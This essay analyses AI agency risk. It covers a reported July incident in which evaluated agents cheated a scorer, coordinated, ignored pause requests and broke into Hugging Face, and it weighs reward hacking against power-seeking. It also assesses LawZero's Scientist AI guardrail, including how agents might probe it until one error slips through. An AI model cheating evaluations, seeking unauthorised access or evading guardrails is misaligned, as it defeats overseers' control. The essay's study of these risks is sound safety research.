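In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio argues that such incidents follow from how companies train their models. In pre-training, models pick up patterns of goal-seeking from text written by people pursuing goals. After reinforcement learning, they keep behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio presents these claims as hypotheses. They imply that the behaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, because a better optimiser finds better ways to get what its training rewarded.

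By the same reasoning, Bengio expects such systems to pursue instrumental goals, and to cooperate when their goals overlap.

OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during training supports the part about reinforcement learning. So does a smaller experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), in which researchers trained a model to persuade another model and rewarded it only for the outcome. The model came to use several dishonest strategies more often. Of the 42 strategies examined, misrepresentation and false information were among those most strongly associated with success, but several honest strategies were associated with it too. A reward based only on the outcome doesn't favor a strategy for being honest.

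Some of what happened in July fits Bengio's account less well. An agent that seeks its own reward should let others take the risks and then use what they learn. METR noticed no free-riding of that kind, and found agents that gave up their own runs for the group. Some of these agents already expected to fail and so had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why agents with nothing to gain wrote tools for strangers. OpenAI's explanation, that a cooperative habit spread beyond the tasks it was meant for, seems better here. Training is still the cause in this explanation, but it produced a misapplied habit rather than a calculated strategy.

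If the trouble comes from reinforcement learning itself, companies need a different way to train powerful models, as Bengio believes. If it comes from particular rewards and habits, they may be able to correct it by rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI says it is now doing. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments is modest evidence for the second view, but nobody has shown that such corrections will work in situations the training didn't cover.

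### Whether the failures are systematic

A model can fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which is more common, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is 10 mg. One model always answers 14. Its average is wrong by 4, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is zero. Another model answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 16. Both have the same total error, but only the first model's mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging many answers would remove the second model's error but not the first's.

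Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, they trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that works step by step towards a target. As model size increased, the models improved faster at learning the right target than at heading for it steadily.

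This suggests that future agents will cause harm more often by accident than by plotting, because an agent whose failures are mostly random is unlikely to carry out a long plan against its owners. It could still do great damage, but engineers have long experience with random failures.

The July attack looks like a counterexample because over 90% of the established agents joined it and nearly all of those METR examined mentioned the scorer, which is far too consistent to be noise. But Hägele and colleagues believed that the scoring in their own tasks matched what people wanted, and they worried that bias would dominate where it didn't. Tests that no honest agent can pass are clearly bad scoring. The results from Hägele and colleagues are therefore a much stronger reason to study how developers specify tasks and rewards, as they recommend, than to expect agents with badly chosen rewards to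 fail at random.

The agents also coordinated poorly. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. They did all this for a score they could have had on the first day. Evidently, a group of agents can act consistently enough to break into a company while still being confused about why it is doing so.

### Reward hacking or power-seeking

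Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. The word does suggest a rebellion, but these agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them. It also draws attention away from the company, which hadn't applied its usual monitoring to the evaluation. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had also noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

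Describing the behaviour more accurately as reward hacking doesn't make it less dangerous. Reward hacking and power-seeking can be the same act if the easiest way to get a score is to take control of the computer that awards it. The theoretical argument predicts that an agent would do this even for a trivial objective.

One way to tell them apart is to see what an agent does with its power once that power no longer helps with the task. Some of the July evidence points to reward hacking. The agent that had organised much of the cheating research seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the others found no link to its own task, although it may have run out of budget. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent assumed there was an outage and decided to wait. Other evidence points the other way. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting whatever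 might be useful to the group. Nobody knows what the agents would have done with their access if they had succeeded, and that would be the crucial evidence. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down.

The incident is good evidence for the early part of Carlsmith's argument. Developers can unintentionally produce agents that seek unauthorised access, and can fail to notice for weeks. It is weak evidence for the later part, in which agents take power from nearly everyone and keep it. These agents did nothing that required planning a month ahead, and people removed them from Hugging Face's systems within days.

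How long that stays true depends on why it is true now. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low weakens with each more capable model, and safeguards and alignment training will have to improve at least as fast to keep the risk low.

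## Estimating the danger from AI without agency

If OpenAI had been testing only tools, nothing would have attacked Hugging Face. But tools can be dangerous too, and a funder needs to estimate how dangerous before deciding how much attention agents deserve. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the danger from tools to be smaller than the danger from agents. He argues that an AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't try to keep that power when people step in. So he finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice the problem, contain it and correct it before it threatened humanity's future. People could fail at any of these steps, so for each way a tool could cause harm, we need to check whether people would notice the problem, whether they could contain it and whether they could correct it.

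### Misuse

The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used software that normally penalised toxic molecules, but had it reward them instead for a talk on misuse at an arms control conference in Switzerland. Within hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The researchers wrote that in decades of using computers to improve health, they had never thought about the possibility of misuse.

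Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the demonstration showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. The alarm seemed unreasonable to von Csefalvay (2022, *A different shade of grey*) because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This argument works well for chemical weapons, since someone who can't produce a known poison gains little from a list of unknown ones. It is weaker for viruses, which spread by themselves and, if new, may get past existing immunity.

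Biological design has since advanced a long way. *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (Kovac, August 2026) describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute with two models trained on the genomes of more than 2 million viruses that infect bacteria. The models generated nearly 300 complete genomes for new viruses, and 16 of them worked. These viruses killed the bacterium *E. coli*, including strains that resisted the natural virus used as a template. The purpose was medical, since bacteria would be less likely to become resistant to a mixture of different viruses. The scientists left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised this precaution but warned that others could partly undo it with further training, and that nobody knows how easily.

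These models are clearly tools. They continue a genome much as a language model continues a sentence, regardless of what anyone does with the virus.

Many such tools are easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. If both sources cover the same 57 tools, as the matching percentages suggest, about eight tools had high potential for misuse and were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

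Chatbots can help with the laboratory work. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. In early experiments using harmless stand-ins for weapons work, AI gave people little or no advantage over an internet search, but a later experiment found a substantial advantage. There are also signs that people are seeking such help. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show that anyone came close to making a weapon, which would also take equipment, materials and practical skill.

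The danger that AI adds depends on how much it raises each attacker's chance of success and how many more people it enables to try. Suppose 20 groups seriously attempt to start a pandemic over ten years, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If AI raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 9.5%, and if AI also doubles the number of groups, it rises to 18%. These inputs are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices.

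Alignment research helps only partly with misuse. A tool that does exactly what its user intends is more dangerous when that user intends harm. A company can train a chatbot to refuse some requests, which puts the designer's intentions ahead of the user's, but a program that designs proteins receives no information about what its user plans to do with them. Users can also remove safeguards from models they have downloaded. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and developing broad antiviral drugs would help whichever program produced a design. Research on agents still matters somewhat, because agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who lack the skill to use them.

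### Answers that nobody can check

Suppose an oracle answers that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that people couldn't verify a superhuman plan themselves, because they couldn't work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, they might tell the program to prefer plans that people can understand.

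A program that chooses explanations for their effect on someone's beliefs can go wrong, as with the patient who hears that death is certain. A program that scores its answers only by how well things turn out might give the patient false information that leads to a good decision, and one that scores them by the patient's happiness might steer the patient towards drugs. All three programs are agents that act through their answers. But if a tool were simply mistaken about the protein, people would be equally unable to tell.

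People can often test an answer without understanding it. Yudkowsky mentions that it took about thirty years to produce a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check one of its solutions by making the moves. A company can test a cancer drug in cells, then in animals, then in a few patients, and stop if it fails. A plan to cool the whole planet is much more dangerous to trust, because no one can test it on another planet first. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019), which reviews Drexler's report on AI services, gives defence against nuclear attack as an example of a field with few past cases to learn from. A wrong answer there could kill millions of people before anyone discovered the mistake.

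People also miss errors they could have found. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described by Bengio and colleagues, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they liked AI. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it. A hospital could therefore come to rely on its software while its doctors lose the skill to check it.

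Alignment research is much more useful here than against misuse, since it includes work on getting models to give true answers and helping people check work they couldn't have done themselves. Most of it would apply to both tools and agents. The possible harm depends on what people do with the answers, and a rule against carrying out untested plans on a large scale would prevent many of the worst cases.

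### Forecasts that make themselves true

An accurate answer can also do harm. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which too many customers withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below 50%, most customers stay calm and the true chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, enough customers panic to raise the true chance to 90%. Only forecasts of 10% and 90% would be accurate, and accuracy alone is no reason for the newspaper to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely.

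A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and what happens, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A lower score is better. The expected score of an accurate forecast p works out as:

expected penalty = p × (1 − p)

This gives 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the two forecasts tie. Now suppose the true chance of a run is 20% when customers are calm and 95% when they panic. The penalties become 0.16 and about 0.05. A predictor that chose its forecasts to get the best score would announce the 95% chance, because the outcome is more certain when customers panic. That predictor would be an agent, even though it only outputs honest probabilities.

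A predictive AI might not even stay honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is generally inaccurate. For example, suppose the true chance of a bank run is 15% plus half the forecast, and the predictor is penalized by its expected squared error. The only accurate forecast is 30%, which has a penalty of 0.21. If the predictor announces 0% instead, the true chance falls to 15% and the penalty falls to 0.15. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the best forecast as close to an accurate one as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No such rule exists for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

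Training that ignores the consequences of forecasts would remove the incentive to manipulate people, but a person or system must still choose between the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives this choice to a separate part of the system that follows explicit, audited criteria. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) would have the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule. One version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling value, so its answer for the bank would contain both 10% and 90%. That answer describes the situation fairly but doesn't help a customer decide whether to withdraw their savings.

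People can follow forecasts that have no merit. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' choices changed. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the AI was improving.

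Medicine has a more serious version of this problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients whom a model predicts have a good chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so the hospital stops treating them, although they are the ones who benefit from treatment. For illustration, suppose 80% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without radiotherapy, while survival with fast-growing tumours is 50% with it and 30% without it. When the hospital stops treating the fast-growing tumours, the survival gap between the groups widens from 30 to 50 percentage points. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and the hospital may take this as a success.

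The hospital could detect the harm by comparing predicted survival (50%) with actual survival (30%). Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers make this comparison much less often than they check how well a model separates the groups. Retraining the model on the new records would hide the problem, because the model would then correctly predict 30%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. A trial comparing patients treated with and without the model would be a more direct check.

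Most of these harms are local, and people can stop them by no longer using the forecast. A forecast that a nuclear-armed neighbour is about to attack could be an exception, if preparing for the attack leads the neighbour to strike first.

### Slow loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seeking power. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. When the paper appeared, workers had been receiving about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of that output. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main income and with it most of their say in what the economy produces.

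States could change in a similar way. A government that depends on taxes from wages loses money when its citizens are sick, badly educated or on strike, so it has a reason to look after them. If most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, that reason becomes much weaker. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them even richer.

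Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on investments or state benefits while machines make more and more of the decisions. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though the country's economy appears to be thriving.

The scenario does involve agents, because AI would need to act as a worker and a manager, but each agent could do exactly what its owner intends. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. Alexander describes a related worry of the researcher Paul Christiano, that AI will be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. Companies that pursue measurable goals would then gain more from AI than people who care about the vague ones.

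*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A ban or a technical obstacle could give people decades to adapt. Early evidence on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment, although others found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. After earlier waves of automation, many workers eventually earned more. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, which AI may also take over. The job figures can't settle this disagreement, because they come from a time when AI couldn't yet do most jobs.

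Votes and property may also matter more than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. This only partly answers the argument, because workers who expect to retire one day also have a reason to support that spending. Another objection is that an AI that served its owner's long-term interests would warn about what was happening. That would help, but a company that heeded the warning and kept its human managers could still lose its customers to a competitor that didn't.

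The first steps of the argument are fairly convincing, because people who aren't needed do lose bargaining power. It is much less clear that they would also permanently lose their votes, property and legal rights. The possible harm is great enough to deserve research, but mostly in economics, law and political science. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that this kind of risk has no single agent or event behind it, so much of the prevention has to come from how society adopts AI and provides for people. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure how much influence people have lost, which would help show whether this is happening.

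### Harm from chatbots today

Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicide. The company has introduced parental controls. Bengio and colleagues also mention news reports of isolated cases in which people became psychotic or killed themselves while using chatbots.

It is unclear how common such harm is. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, roughly 490,000 people by Bengio and colleagues' estimate. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and people with existing problems tend to use chatbots more. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence in early 2026 that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, but some research suggests that they can amplify delusions in already vulnerable people. Studies of "AI companions", chatbots designed for emotional attachment, have had mixed results on whether they make people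 lonelier.

A chatbot could make a delusion worse by flattering the user. Suppose a user writes that he has discovered a secret code in the newspaper, and the chatbot praises his insight. The model may be imitating conversations in which people encourage each other. Training on human ratings may also have given it a fixed habit of praise, which would be a tool failure, like a scale that always reads two kilos light. Or it may choose praise because it predicts that the user will approve, which would be a mild form of agency.

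Researchers could help to separate these explanations by telling the model that the user gives low ratings to praise and high ratings to criticism. A model with a fixed habit would go on flattering, while one that seeks approval would start to criticise. A model that only follows instructions might also start to criticise, so the researchers would need other cases in which the information about ratings wasn't an obvious hint to do so.

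The company may be choosing outputs for their effects even if the model isn't. If the company keeps whichever version makes people chat longest, it and the model together select for users' attachment. In Alexander's account, Drexler worried more about this sort of product, such as an endlessly addictive social network, than about AI services turning against people. A sensible remedy in all of these cases is to change what the training and the business reward, so alignment research can help before anyone settles whether flattery counts as agency.

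### Whether people would notice and correct the harm

Carlsmith's claim holds up best on how easily people can correct AI tools. A hospital can stop using a survival model in an afternoon, and a company can retrain a chatbot that flatters too much, without either program resisting. Openly released tools are harder to correct, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

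His claim is weaker on whether people would notice the harm. The radiotherapy model looks more successful after it has begun to harm patients, a bank forecast of 90% proves accurate even though it caused the panic, and an economy can grow while most people lose influence over it. An agent that hides its actions might be even harder to catch, but tools can do damage for years because people are measuring the wrong thing.

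The two clearest routes to catastrophe are misuse and the slow loss of human influence. In both, people resist efforts to stop the harm, even though the software doesn't. A terrorist will hide from the police, and companies that profit from replacing workers will lobby against limits. Carlsmith was writing about unintended AI behaviour, so misuse doesn't contradict him, and he is probably right that a tool's own mistakes will seldom threaten humanity as a whole. But a world with only tools could still be dangerous. For the next few years, an engineered pandemic seems the most serious of these dangers.

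| Route | Worst plausible severity | Reversibility | Research that bears on it | Help from alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of biological tools | Global catastrophe | Poor once a pathogen spreads or a dangerous model is public | DNA screening, outbreak detection, antivirals, control of access | Some, mainly through refusals |
| Answers nobody can check | Catastrophe if people carry out an untestable plan on a large scale | Good for small trials, poor for a single large attempt | Truthful answers, methods of checking, automation bias | Large |
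| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Usually local, but possibly a financial crisis or a war | Usually good once noticed, though not for those already harmed | Scoring rules, trials of forecasts in use | Moderate to large |
| Slow loss of human influence | Permanent loss of control over society | Good early, perhaps very poor later | Economics, law, political institutions, measures of influence | Some, but not enough alone |
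| Harm from chatbots | Death or lasting illness for some users | Products are easy to change, but deaths are final | Long-term health studies, protections for children, training against flattery | Large for flattery, smaller for other causes |

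## Checking a proposal for capable AI without agency

Companies already sell agents, so a highly capable AI without agency will probably exist only if somebody sets out to build one. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build one. Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed its design, called Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero's researchers released in July 2026, gives a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to make the central part of the system dangerous. Its theorem is sound, but how much safety it provides depends on assumptions that nobody has tested yet.

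### The design

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness (whether it prefers some outcomes to others) and intelligence. A bathroom scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a weight. A chess program has few affordances but is goal-directed, since it prefers winning to losing. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, limited affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

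LawZero would start by rewriting each training record either as a plain fact, "X", or as a report, "someone claimed X". Direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of programs that have been run count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a report with its source and date. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes around the Earth, but the report that he wrote this is true. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while a model trained on the rewritten data should mostly learn more about the people who make such claims.

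LawZero calls this step contextualization. It also has a safety purpose. People write to persuade, flatter and get their way, and a model that learns to imitate their text may pick up those habits. The rewritten data instead presents the text as something to explain.

The central part, called the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 5%. Training pushes these answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a claim has after someone starts with an initial estimate, called the prior, and updates it on all the data:

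posterior = prior × (chance of the data if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the data)

Suppose a bridge is closed on 1% of days. A newspaper reports a closure on 90% of the days when the bridge is closed and on 0.1% of the days when it is open. After such a report, the probability that the bridge is closed rises to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90%. If the same words come from a prankster who posts them at random, the probability stays at 1%, so the data has to include who said what.

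Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every claim about the world, so the network only approximates it. LawZero's researchers call the Predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the prior and the data and not on the answers' effects, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

Another part, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain what the data contains. If a newspaper claims that a bridge has closed, the Explainer must include the possibility that the bridge really has closed. For an unproven mathematical claim, it might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each proposed statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer can safely produce misleading arguments, because the Predictor checks them. Mathematicians have shown that a weak but reliable checker can make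 good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

Finally, a scaffold controls which answers reach the user. Before releasing an answer, it runs a check called the guardrail, in which the Predictor estimates the chance of harm if the user receives the answer and the chance if the user doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

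The guardrail measures the added risk in log-odds:

added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 30% with it, releasing the answer changes the odds from 1:99 to 3:7, an added risk of about 3.7. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 60% has an added risk of only 0.4, although the increase is ten percentage points. Designers would therefore need a much lower threshold for harms that are already likely. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false for a flood warning.

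### Consequence invariance

A forecaster rewarded for being right may learn to change the outcome, as in the bank run example. LawZero's remedy is consequence invariance, which means training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The training signal depends only on how well the Predictor accounts for a fixed set of data.

The Predictor can still answer questions about effects, including the effects of its own answers. For the bank forecast, it would estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper announced 10%, and the chance if the newspaper announced 90%. Heitzig points out that the scaffold then has to choose between the two self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions remains an open problem.

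*Safety from Honesty* also gives a stricter, mathematical version of the rule. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. In the paper's example, a number goes up or down by one at each step. The released forecast sets the odds of each direction, which always stay between 25% and 75%. A forecaster that treats up and down as mirror images can't push the number towards 5 from every starting point, because it would have to push just as hard towards −5. But it could push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Few outcomes that people care about come in such symmetrical pairs, so the plain rule against rewarding effects probably provides most of the protection.

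A company could break that rule without changing the training code. If it trained five Predictors, released them all and kept the one customers liked best, it would be selecting for the effects of their answers. The paper also forbids this, so developers would have to give up a very common way of improving a product.

### The safety theorem

The theorem is about a harm that the designers specify in advance, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit. The researchers then sort all possible Predictors into groups with about the same "loss", a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. At any point in training:

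chance that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of the groups before training, when the networks' weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the limit is 100%, and the theorem provides no protection.

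The proof takes only a few lines. In every group, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all the groups is too. This only requires that C exists. To conclude that the danger is small, LawZero needs several further assumptions:

- R is tiny, because serious harm would take many matching errors and few networks would make them all.
- C is modest, because training that follows consequence invariance could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.
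- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer people towards harm.
- Even a perfect copy of the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail.

The last assumption could fail even if each answer passes the guardrail. If a hundred answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of the same harm, and their effects are additive, together they multiply the odds by about 148. The paper leaves it to whoever deploys the system to show that this won't happen.

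Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Random networks are almost never good predictors, so researchers can't estimate R for accurate Predictors just by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. Testers could also search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is too large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

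The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't assume C is modest. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. But any Predictor a company releases will have had only a limited amount of training.

### Twenty mistakes or one

Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 approvals, so it can proceed only if the guardrail underestimates the danger every time. Each underestimate has a one in ten chance. If the underestimates are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. If a single cause produces all 20, and that cause has a one in ten chance of being present, the chance is one in ten.

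Real cases probably lie in between. If c is the chance of a shared cause, and the errors are otherwise independent, then:

chance of all 20 = c + (1 − c) × 0.1²⁰

Even if c is only one in a thousand, the total is about one in a thousand. Almost all of the risk then comes from the shared cause, so the number of approvals hardly matters.

LawZero's researchers give a larger example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals for each user. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers call this figure illustrative and say correctly that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But they expect R to be tiny for a similar reason. They think a pattern of many matching errors would be rare because so many other patterns are possible.

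Shared causes seem quite likely in a neural network, because it uses the same internal features for many questions. For example, a feature that responds to routine maintenance might lower the estimated harm of anything described as maintenance. An agent could then describe all 20 steps of an attack as maintenance. The researchers address this by requiring training to include a substantial share of questions about harm, so a feature that distorts many harm estimates should increase the loss, and training should correct it. This works well for common errors, but an error that appears only in rare situations would barely affect the loss.

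According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous Predictors should become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows, but this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on how often errors share a cause, which researchers would have to measure in real Predictors.

### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only dangerous tendencies that arise inside the Predictor. It leaves out:

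- Misuse. Someone could use accurate answers to make a weapon.
- Honest mistakes. If the data contains no sign that a chemical is poisonous, the posterior may underestimate the danger too.
- Larger agents built on the Predictor. A program could use its forecasts to choose actions.
- Attacks on the system, such as carefully worded questions or false records planted in the data.
- Groups of Predictors that influence each other.

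These are reasonable limits for a single paper, but misuse is probably the most serious danger from tools over the next few years. The guardrail is meant to help prevent it, and LawZero expects some familiar tricks to work less well. For example, the system would treat an instruction to ignore all previous instructions only as the fact that somebody wrote those words. But the theorem doesn't show that the guardrail would stop a determined attacker.

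### What LawZero has built and tested

By late November 2026, LawZero had not published a test of the Predictor, and the only experiment on its research page used existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained. The result matters for research on self-awareness, but it isn't evidence that the Scientist AI works.

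Some of the design is also unfinished. The July paper describes what the rewritten data must look like but gives no complete method for producing it. A language model could sort facts from claims, but its mistakes would then enter the training data. The researchers also assume that the Predictor will learn the difference between "X" and "someone claimed X" in subjects where almost all the data consists of claims. They propose testing this by asking the same question in both forms, and by checking whether answers stay consistent when the wording or language changes.

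LawZero has the means to run such tests. It started with $40 million from philanthropists. In July it had about 40 staff, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's main parts at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Some of the money will pay for an office in Berlin, Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

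Those products may differ from the system in the paper. Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and that LawZero may work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build its methods into their models. The Predictor in the paper instead starts from random weights, because a trained language model has already learned to imitate people. A product built on such a model might still be safer than its competitors, but the theorem as stated would not apply to it.

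### Using a predictor to watch agents

LawZero wants Scientist AI to begin as a guardrail for other companies' agents, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch causes harm, and the scaffold would block the patch if that chance was too high. LawZero could offer this guardrail without persuading anyone to give up agents.

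False alarms could make such a guardrail hard to use. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones would miss about one harmful action every ten days. But it would block about 1,000 harmless actions a day, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Staff who have to review every alarm may soon start approving the blocked actions without much thought.

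An agent may also look for a way past the guardrail. If it can achieve the same harm in 20 different ways, and the guardrail underestimates each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Independent errors make the Predictor very unlikely to carry out a long harmful plan by itself, but they help an agent that repeatedly tries to get past a guardrail, because it needs only one error. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer, so developers should expect this kind of search. A guardrail could limit how often an agent may try again, or treat repeated attempts as a warning sign.

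The guardrail's estimates also come from a single Predictor, so one fault could affect all of them. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. For instance, an access limit that stops an agent from reaching the payroll system would still work if the Predictor failed to recognise a theft.

### Objections and replies

A strong predictor might need to plan. To forecast a chess champion's next move, a network may have to search through possible moves much as the champion would. Carlsmith acknowledged in 2021 that planning could arise inside a text predictor without its makers intending it. This ability would become dangerous if the Predictor used it to choose its answers based on the effects they would have.

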